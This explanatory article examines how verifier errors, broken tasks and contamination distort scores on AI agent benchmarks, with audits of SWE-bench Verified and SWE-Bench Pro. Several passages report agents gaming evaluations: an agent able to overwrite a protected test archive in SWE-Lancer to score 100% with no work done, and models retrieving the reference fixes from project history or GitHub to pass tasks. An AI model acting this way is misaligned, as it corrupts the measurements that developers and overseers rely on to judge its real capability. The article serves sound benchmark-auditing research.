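# How checkable answers affect the reliability of AI agent benchmarks in coding, reasoning and web tasks

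## What a verifier does and how its errors change a score

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, which developers and researchers use to compare agents and track progress from one model to the next. Each task has an instruction (fix this bug, cancel that reservation) and an environment to work in, usually an isolated copy of a website, a code repository or a whole computer. It also has a verifier, which is a program, test suite, answer key or second language model used to judge whether the attempt succeeded. The score is the share of attempts that the verifier marks as successful.

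Grading was less of a concern in older AI tests. On a multiple-choice exam, the model picks a letter and a program compares it with the key. An agent's work might instead result in a rewritten source file or a database with one row changed, and there are usually many ways to get it right. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) identify these unstructured outcomes and the complicated environments agents need as the two things that make agent benchmarks hard to build well.

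Benchmarks decide success in three broad ways. When the task is to write code, the verifier can run it. SWE-bench, for example, gives the agent a bug report from a real software project, then runs tests on the agent's repair. Running code shows only whether it works on the inputs that the tests try. KernelBench, which asks for fast routines for graphics chips, checked each routine on random numbers but kept the data's shape and memory layout fixed. Routines that would fail under another layout passed, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of routines counted as correct by about 31 percentage points.

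When a question has one right answer, the verifier compares the agent's reply with a reference answer. It can require an identical string, search for the reference answer within the reply, or have a language model (a model judge) decide. Requiring an identical string marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently. Searching within the reply accepts more of these answers, but it also passes an agent that lists every possible answer.

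In the remaining tasks, the agent carries out a whole procedure, such as booking a flight, changing a setting or posting a listing. The verifier is an end-state check, which inspects the files, database or page that the agent left behind. Whoever writes the check has to foresee every acceptable final state and choose a sign of success that nothing else produces. In one case, CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on vulnerable web applications, used a sign that failed attacks could also produce. The attack inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and times the delay. The verifier looked for SLEEP in the database log, where the word appears whether or not the database executes the command. According to Zhu and colleagues' measurements, this overstated agents' performance by 32.5 points.

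### Wrong verdicts and broken tasks

The ground truth is whether an attempt did what the task asked, and a verifier estimates this from limited evidence. It can pass an attempt that did not do the task, which is a false acceptance, or fail one that did, which is a false rejection. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic verdicts on 1,302 web agent runs with expert labels and found many errors of both kinds. In one run, the agent was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart but did not buy it, and a model judge passed the run as a completed purchase. Another task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but a scripted check failed it because the reply was not those three words alone.

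Sometimes the whole task is broken, meaning that its instructions, environment or verifier prevent the result from reflecting the agent's ability. For example, a website may have changed its layout since the check was written, or a server may limit how many requests an agent can send.

Zhu and colleagues sort all these problems under two conditions. Task validity holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the verdict matches real success. A score reflects ability only if both conditions hold. Impossible tasks and shortcuts break task validity, while tests too weak to catch a wrong repair break outcome validity. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. The two conditions can be hard to separate in practice. Zhu and colleagues'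 leading example of poor task validity is an agent that did nothing and still passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, but their checklist lists this flaw under outcome validity.

### How the errors add up

A little algebra shows what wrong verdicts do to a score. Let *p* be the true success rate, the share of attempts that really do the task. Let *a* be the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Correct attempts make up *p* of the total and contribute *a·p* to the score. Wrong attempts make up 1 − *p* and contribute *f*·(1 − *p*). The score *S* is the sum:

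*S* = *a·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

A perfect verifier has *a* = 1 and *f* = 0, so *S* equals *p*. A good but imperfect verifier might have *a* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05. If it checks 2,000 attempts by a weak agent that truly solves 5% of its tasks, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct attempts and 95 of the 1,900 wrong ones. The agent scores 9.25%, nearly double its true success rate, and just over half of its passes are false.

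A strong agent that truly solves 95% has the opposite problem. The verifier accepts 1,710 of its 1,900 correct attempts and 5 of its 100 wrong ones, so the agent scores 85.75%. Of the 285 attempts the verifier rejects, 190, or two thirds, are correct.

| True success rate | Score | False passes among all passes | False failures among all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.25% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 56% | 3.6% | 14% |
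| 95% | 85.75% | 0.3% | 67% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but the mix of correct and incorrect attempts changes. When agents are weak, nearly all their attempts are wrong, so even a small *f* yields many false passes, and an auditor with limited time should read the passes. As agents improve, there are fewer wrong attempts to pass and more correct ones to reject, so the auditor should read the failures instead. A verifier that looked slightly lenient when a benchmark was released can therefore end up with errors that mostly withhold credit, even if its code hasn't changed. With these error rates, even a flawless agent would score only 90%.

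*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point where the bias changes direction. The raw score is too high when the true rate is below *f*/(1 − *a* + *f*) and too low when it is above. This threshold is one third for the verifier in the table and three quarters for a more lenient judge that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones.

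Some benchmarks let an agent try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt passes, which gives a lenient verifier more chances to pass a wrong answer. If *f*, the probability that the verifier passes a wrong attempt, is 0.05 and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in four wrong attempts is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

### Recovering the true rate

Anyone who knows *a* and *f* can turn the formula round:

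*p* = (*S* − *f*)/(*a* − *f*)

For the verifier in the table, the correction turns a score of 56% into 0.51/0.85, or 60%, which is the true score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for scores that come from model judges. The correction can be large. An agent that solves nothing would get a raw score of 30% from the lenient judge just described, so a raw score of 30% from that judge is corrected to 0%.

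The same correction works for counting faulty tasks. *SALUS* (2026) presents a system that flags errors in benchmarks of database queries. The system misses some errors and flags some sound tasks, so *SALUS* measures both rates on 200 hand-checked tasks per benchmark and uses them to correct the raw count. It estimates that about 37% of tasks contain errors in a November 2025 update of the BIRD benchmark, and about 27% in the Spider benchmark.

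Nobody knows *a* and *f* in advance, and estimating them requires attempts that people have judged by hand. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, estimated them from the expert labels of AgentRewardBench. The benchmarks' own scripted checks rejected 42.3% of the runs that experts counted as successes and understated the overall success rate by 8.6 points. By the formula, those numbers imply that the scripts accepted only about 4% of the failed runs. A judge built on the small model GPT-4o-mini accepted 18.0% of the failed runs and overstated success by 7.9 points. The agents in that collection date from early 2025, so the figures illustrate how large such errors can get but are not estimates of current verifiers' error rates. The expert labels are also imperfect. When a second annotator labelled one agent's runs on one of the benchmarks, the two annotators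 agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

Dividing by *a* − *f* also magnifies any noise in the estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples with the lenient judge, narrowing the confidence interval for the true rate to less than 10 points takes about 200 hand-labelled attempts, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of attempts. As *a* − *f* approaches zero, the verdicts carry almost no information about correctness, and no formula can recover what is missing.

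### Comparing two agents

Many readers of a leaderboard care less about the true rate than about who is ahead. Suppose the verifier has the same *a* and *f* for agents A and B. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub> = (*a* − *f*)·(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)

With *a* − *f* at 0.85, a true lead of 10 points shows up as 8.5. The smaller lead is harder to tell from luck, but the order of the models holds as long as *a* exceeds *f*. A simulation in *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of code, supports this. Deliberate label errors changed every model's score by nearly the same proportion. In all but one setting, at most 3 of the 45 or 66 pairs of models changed places, and only when their scores were already close. In the remaining setting, 9 of 66 pairs did. For part of the simulation, though, every model faced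 exactly the same wrong labels, which isn't guaranteed with real verifiers.

A verifier's error rates can differ between agents simply because the agents phrase their answers differently. If agent A answers in full sentences and agent B in single words, an exact-match verifier will reject more of A's correct answers. Suppose A solves 60% of tasks and B solves 55%. The verifier accepts 80% of A's correct attempts, 95% of B's, and 5% of wrong attempts from either. Then A scores 50% and B scores 54.5%.

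Reversals like this happen in practice. On a sample of tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on copies of ordinary websites, experts in a study by Lù and colleagues judged that GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the open model Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%. The scripted checks put Qwen ahead, with 29.5% to GPT-4o's 25.6%. Equal error rates cannot reverse an order, so the scripts must have erred at different rates on the two agents. They accepted at most about 61% of GPT-4o's successes. The sample held at most 100 tasks, so Qwen's lead under the scripts was no more than four runs. Across the four agents in the collection, Huang finds that the scripts and the GPT-4o-mini judge each reversed one of the six pairwise orders. The judge's reversal changed the winner from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-4o.

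*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a larger reversal on biology questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two model judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were far worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers. For one judge, *a* − *f* was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen. Applying the inverse formula with a single pair of error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful. The correction therefore requires *a* and *f* from the agent's own attempts, and a verifier that can tell right from wrong reasonably well.

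### Tasks that nobody can pass

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that errors fall on attempts at random. But a broken task can cause every attempt at it to fail, however good. If a share *b* of the tasks is impossible to pass, no agent can score above 1 − *b*, even with a perfect verifier on the rest. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, no longer worked because live websites had changed since its release. For the Chrome tasks, *b* is therefore about 0.28 and the highest possible score is about 72%. An agent that scored 70% on them would have passed nearly all the working tasks, but a reader could think it had another 30 points to gain.

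An agent can recover from a random false rejection by trying again, but it will fail a broken task every time. A score above 1 − *b*, where *b* is the share of broken tasks, is therefore a warning sign. The agent may have seen the expected answers in training or during the run (contamination), or it may have interfered with the verifier.

### Testing the verifier itself

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that a verifier's error rates don't appear in its source code or on a leaderboard. Measuring them requires running the verifier on attempts whose correctness is known independently. *Veritas* builds most of these attempts from the reference solution, which is the benchmark's own solution to the task. The reference solution must pass, and if it fails, the task or the environment is broken. A no-op, which is an attempt that does nothing, must fail. A near-miss must also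 fail, because it is the reference solution with one small error, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong argument. A valid alternative must pass, because it differs from the reference solution only in a harmless way, such as looking up an extra record without changing anything. Some benchmarks now require tests of this kind before they admit a task.

A verifier should be tested on the reference solution, a no-op, near-misses and valid alternatives, because leaving out any of these lets some useless verifier through. A verifier that accepts everything will correctly pass the reference solution, and one that rejects everything will correctly fail the no-op. A verifier that accepts only the reference solution gets both right and also rejects every near-miss. Only valid alternatives expose its error, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *VerifierBench*. Writing a verifier can therefore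 be harder than solving the task, because the verifier has to recognise every good solution, while the solver needs only one.

To measure how hard it is to write a verifier, Yin and colleagues had 19 language models write verifiers for 222 tasks and ran them on 4,993 prepared attempts. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of correct attempts and rejected between 79% and 96% of wrong ones. The paper's main measure adds the two rates and subtracts 100, which gives *a* − *f* in percentage points. The best model in the common set-up, GPT-6-astra, reached 62.1, so if one agent truly led another by 10 points, the measured lead would be about 6. One of GPT-6-astra's verifiers, from a run in a different set-up, used a list of permitted tools that omitted a lookup the task allowed, and it rejected all nine correct attempts. The model had tested its draft only on an attempt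 without that lookup and never confirmed that any complete, correct attempt would pass.

VerifierBench's prepared attempts also include deliberate attacks, because *f* is an average over honest mistakes and an agent that exploits the verifier can raise it much higher. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password and score 100% without completing any jobs.

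Prepared attempts can be mislabeled. A near-miss has to actually fail the task, but cutting the last line of a script sometimes removes only a printed message. Zhang and colleagues therefore resolve by hand every case where the verdict disagrees with the intended label. They also describe success on such a suite as necessary but not sufficient, since it covers only the attempts that someone thought to build, and real agents may fail or succeed in other ways. For the same reason, the acceptance rates on a prepared suite are not the *a* and *f* of the score formula, which have to come from a sample of the agent's own attempts, with people deciding which ones did the task.

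## SWE-bench Verified: tests taken from real code changes

SWE-bench grades agents with tests that programmers wrote for another purpose, which explains many of the flaws that later audits found. Researchers released the benchmark in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the mathematics library SymPy. Each task comes from two public records on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. One is an issue, in which someone reports a bug or requests a feature. The other is the pull request that resolved it, a set of edits that the project's maintainers reviewed and accepted.

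Each task starts from a copy of the project as it stood just before the pull request's edits. The agent receives this copy and the text of the issue, and must produce a patch, meaning a set of edits. It does not receive the pull request, which supplies both the reference solution (the edits to the program) and the verifier (the test files that the pull request added or changed).

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that the verifier runs. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference solution is in place, so passing them should mean the agent has resolved the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the reference solution and catch patches that break something else. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

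This construction guarantees that the reference solution passes and that unchanged code fails, but not that the tests judge other patches correctly. The programmer who wrote the tests had only one patch to check, and as OpenAI explained in a later review of coding benchmarks, such tests validate that specific change, not every possible solution. They can therefore reject a valid alternative because it lacks a detail that only the original patch happened to have, or accept a nearly correct patch because it contains a mistake the original programmer didn't make.

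### How 93 developers chose 500 tasks

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. The issue behind scikit-learn-14520 is that a function accepts a setting called `copy` and then ignores it. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the test requires a warning in the exact words they chose in a discussion that the agent cannot see.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team recruited 93 developers to screen a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers independently graded each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. This flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other problems included, the screening removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI picked 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks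 to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks may explain part of the rise, but scores also went up among tasks of similar difficulty.

Both graded questions concern errors that make an agent look worse than it is. The developers could report the opposite error, tests so weak that a wrong patch passes, only in a free-text box for other major problems. Weak tests are also harder to notice by reading, because the fault is a missing test case. After the screening, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

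### The tasks that o3 kept failing

Over six months, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers flagged.

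The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all tasks, the tests enforced a particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous defects.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are overly strict. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's structure. The issue is that these diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name in its opening lines. The issue text doesn't include that name. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops with an error at the import and never runs the tests, so the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

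In sympy-18199, the tests cover work the agent was never asked to do. The SymPy function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function leaves out the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. But the original pull request resolved three issues and, among other changes, extended the function to divisors that are not prime. The task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two issues.

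### A ceiling that memory can raise

OpenAI's reviewers found defects they considered serious in 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%), which is about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If none of those 82 tasks could be passed, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, would have been within 3 points of that maximum, and the slow progress would be weak evidence about the models' abilities.

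The real ceiling is less certain, mainly because the 82 tasks may not all be impossible to pass. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that OpenAI selected its 138 tasks because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. This selection matters little for the ceiling, because o3 regularly solved the other 362 tasks, so they are evidently passable.

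A later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, at most 51 tasks are impossible to pass, so the highest possible score is at least 89.8%.

A model can pass tests that the issue doesn't fully specify because it remembers the published code. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. According to GPT-5.2's written reasoning, Django had perhaps added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the copy of the code the model was working on might be older. An agent working from the issue alone would have had to guess the parameter's name.

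Strict tests therefore wrongly reject fewer attempts by a model that has memorized the original fix than by one that has not. Two equally skilled models can then get different scores because one was trained on more of the project's later history. Removing the benchmark's files from the training data would not fully solve this, because release notes may also contain the details the tests require.

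OpenAI tested how widely models had memorised the benchmark by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model graded how much new information about the task each reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For the "strong" cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much itself.

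All three models reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers of the change.

These examples show that models were exposed to the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it does not say how much more likely or how many tasks were contaminated. It stopped publishing its own Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tests from real code changes.

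### Strict tests across the whole benchmark

OpenAI's audit left 362 tasks unexamined. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model received the issue and the tests, but not the reference solution, and predicted whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as too strict only if both models predicted that some correct fix would fail. This method flagged 89% of the tasks that human auditors had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine.

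It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. One of them, django-16667, is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the issue. Returning the submitted values would also stop the crash and match how the field already treats other invalid dates, but it fails the test.

The 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Agents can still pass some flagged tasks by guessing or remembering what the test requires.

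The flagged tasks could also have a low success rate because they are harder. To test this, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Counting them as successes would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total, raising its score by up to 12 percentage points.

Some of these patches may be wrong, because looser tests accept more incorrect patches as well as more correct ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed too. The difference between this and the 61% for flagged tasks is good evidence that the flagged tests reject correct work, but 12 points is probably too high an estimate of how much they lower the leading agents' scores.

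### Wrong patches that pass

An auditor can find an overly strict test by comparing it with the issue, but usually needs a wrong patch that passes to find a weak one. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such patches among submissions to the December 2024 leaderboard. They had GPT-4o write extra tests from the issue, the existing tests and the project's code, then ran these tests on the reference solution and on the patches that had passed. Two authors examined each case by hand when a patch and the reference solution got different results.

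One task, seaborn-3010, requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test covers only the case where both inputs, *x* and *y*, have missing values. One agent's patch deleted the missing values from each input separately, so if only *x* had missing values, the two inputs had different lengths and the function raised an error. An added test of this case exposed the mistake.

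The added tests uncovered 92 wrong patches on 26 tasks. A further check uncovered 79 wrong patches, with a small overlap between the two groups. These 79 were missed because of errors in the parser, the short program SWE-bench uses to read the test log and record which tests passed, rather than because of weak tests. When a result ran over two lines, the parser could record a comment as the test's name. Correcting the parser changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks.

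Yu and colleagues found 169 patches that had wrongly passed on SWE-bench Verified, and correcting these results changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents (24.4%). On SWE-bench Lite, a separate selection of 300 tasks, 18 of 44 agents (40.9%) changed rank. The score changes were small. The leader on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the runner-up.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, found far more errors. GPT-5 wrote the tests with access to the reference solution. It first wrote tests for the issue and extended them to cover lines around the fix that they had not yet run. It then created nearly correct solutions that still passed, and wrote more tests to catch them.

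The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The rejected patches covered 251 tasks. TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The previous runner-up took the lead with 65.4%.

The choice of agents does not explain why the two projects differ so much, because SWE-ABS also ran UTBoost's tests on the same 11,041 patches, and they rejected only 105. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, and seeing the reference solution makes it easier to find behaviour that the original tests miss. Most of the gap appeared with SWE-ABS's first batch of tests, which lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points, out of a final 14.6, before any search for unused lines or near-misses. The standards of proof also differed, because UTBoost reviewed disagreements by hand before calling a patch wrong, while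 SWE-ABS counts every patch that fails its final tests as wrong.

### Whether the added tests are too strict

When the patches stay the same, adding tests can only turn passes into failures, so scores can fall even if the new tests are unfair. A model given the reference solution can write tests that require incidental details of that solution. In pytest-7205, a testing tool crashed when it displayed certain data. The reference solution fixed the crash and also happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and one of SWE-ABS's tests required that limit.

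The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks, found tests of this kind on 53 of them, and corrected or removed those tests before reporting the main results. The paper gives the false-negative rate as 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues point out, this is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

SWE-ABS also reports results without those 53 tasks, and the number of rejected patches falls from 2,184 to 1,683. Even after the corrections, then, the 53 tasks account for 23% of all rejections but make up only 11% of the benchmark. Agents may just make more mistakes on these tasks, but some of the excessive strictness could also remain.

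In django-10973, the paper's opening example, Django has to pass a database password to another program, and the reference solution first converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches skip the conversion and pass the original tests, but fail an added test in which the password is a number. The example is debatable because the paper's summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords.

Other rejections are much clearer. In django-16527, a button for saving a copy of a record should appear for anyone with permission to add records. One agent's patch also required permission to change records, so it hid the button from users who could add records but not change them.

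Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often a difference from the reference solution is an error. They took 877 passing patches from three agents and had a language model write tests that would pass on either the patch or the reference solution and fail on the other. These tests revealed a difference for 29.6% of the patches. They examined 77 of these patches closely and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify which behaviour was right. Tests that enforced the reference solution's behaviour in all 77 cases would be clearly justified in fewer than a third of them.

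SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's own tests, rather than tests written by a model, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, after adding the errors they found by hand and assuming that the 77 patches were typical of those that differed.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, took more precautions against unfair tests. They rewrote the reference solution without changing its behaviour, and kept a new test only if the rewritten versions passed it. The success rates of the ten best agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%, less than under SWE-ABS. The researchers also found that on 77% of tasks, at least one version of the reference solution with deliberately changed behaviour passed the original tests. Gaps in the tests are therefore much more common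 than agents' patches that pass because of them.

| Check applied to patches that had passed | Patches | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All of the project's own tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out the 53 tasks with corrected tests | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 11,041 | 19.8% |

SWE-bench Verified clearly passes some wrong patches, but the number is much less certain. The 877 patches come from older agents than the 11,041, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The best-supported estimate of the error rate is around a tenth, because it relies on developers' own tests and on errors that people confirmed. SWE-ABS's figure of a fifth is better treated as an upper estimate.

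### What maintainers would accept

All of these studies measure whether a patch works, but a project's maintainers also consider whether they want it in their code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each patch.

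Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as its baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automatic tests did.

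Maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, but only some of those were false acceptances by the tests. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the benchmark was not designed to measure. The agents also had only one try, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

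METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's finding that 23% of tasks are too strict, but with only 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 18%. The maintainers also applied a higher standard. If they turned down a working patch for its style, METR would not count it as wrongly rejected by the tests.

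The maintainers' 68% baseline shows how much human verdicts can vary, while a working test suite should give the same verdict on the same patch every time. This repeatability allowed several teams to regrade the same public patches and trace each disagreement to a particular test, but it does not make the verdict correct. SWE-ABS's added tests lower the scores of 30 leading submissions by an average of 14.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests raise the scores of the top 30 by 6.6 to 12 points. An agent with an official score of 75% could therefore consistently score about 60% with the added tests and more than 80% with the loosened ones.

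## SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE: borrowed tests and purpose-written tests

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, a company that provides evaluation services to AI developers, had released this harder successor in 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, including 731 public tasks from 11 projects. The tasks are longer than those in SWE-bench, and a fix often spans several files. But the verifier still consists of tests borrowed from each project's history.

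Scale AI tried to make the borrowed tests fairer by giving the agent more information. For each task, people wrote a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new functions. The agent should then not have to guess a name like `get_annotation`, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, but only if the writer notices every detail the tests depend on.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac. When vuls cannot read an application's name, the test expects the name of its folder without the ".app" ending. The writer of the instructions forgot to mention removing the ending, so agents reported "Sample.app" instead of "Sample" and failed.

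### OpenAI's audit

In the paper that introduced *SWE-Bench Pro*, the best model, GPT-5, scored 23.3%. Eight months later, the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI then audited those tasks and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and searched each project for conventions that might settle an apparent ambiguity. They repeated this several times per task before a researcher made the final judgment, which led to 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, being classed as broken. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken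 tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

Most of the defects were of four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.

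Only low-coverage tests cause false acceptances. The other defects make correct attempts fail.

The engineers' labels for the type of defect overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, which doesn't measure agreement on whether a task was broken. The engineers and agents differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in depth. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it could miss tasks with weak tests, which produce few failures.

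OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro. The firm had found models copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

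### Scoring 80.3% when about 30% of tasks are broken

If no agent could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks and failing 144. Even if all 144 failures were among the 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, the model must have passed the other 105. If only 200 tasks were broken, which was the agents' lower count, it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks.

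Weak tests account for some of these passes, but the engineers named low coverage as the most common issue in only about 69 tasks. At least 36 of the 105 passes therefore came on tasks where they mainly saw another defect. As on SWE-bench Verified, a model can pass an overly strict test by guessing or remembering the expected detail.

Models could also look up the answer, because SWE-Bench Pro gave agents a copy of each project with its full history, including the fix. Datacurve, the startup that built the competing benchmark DeepSWE, checked a sample of runs for this. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 retrieved the fix in more than 12% of their reviewed runs. These runs made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never retrieved the fix in the sample.

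Removing the history did not prevent copying, because the same code was on GitHub. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it lost make up nearly 16% of the public set. Copying is especially useful on an overly strict task, since the original fix contains every detail the tests require.

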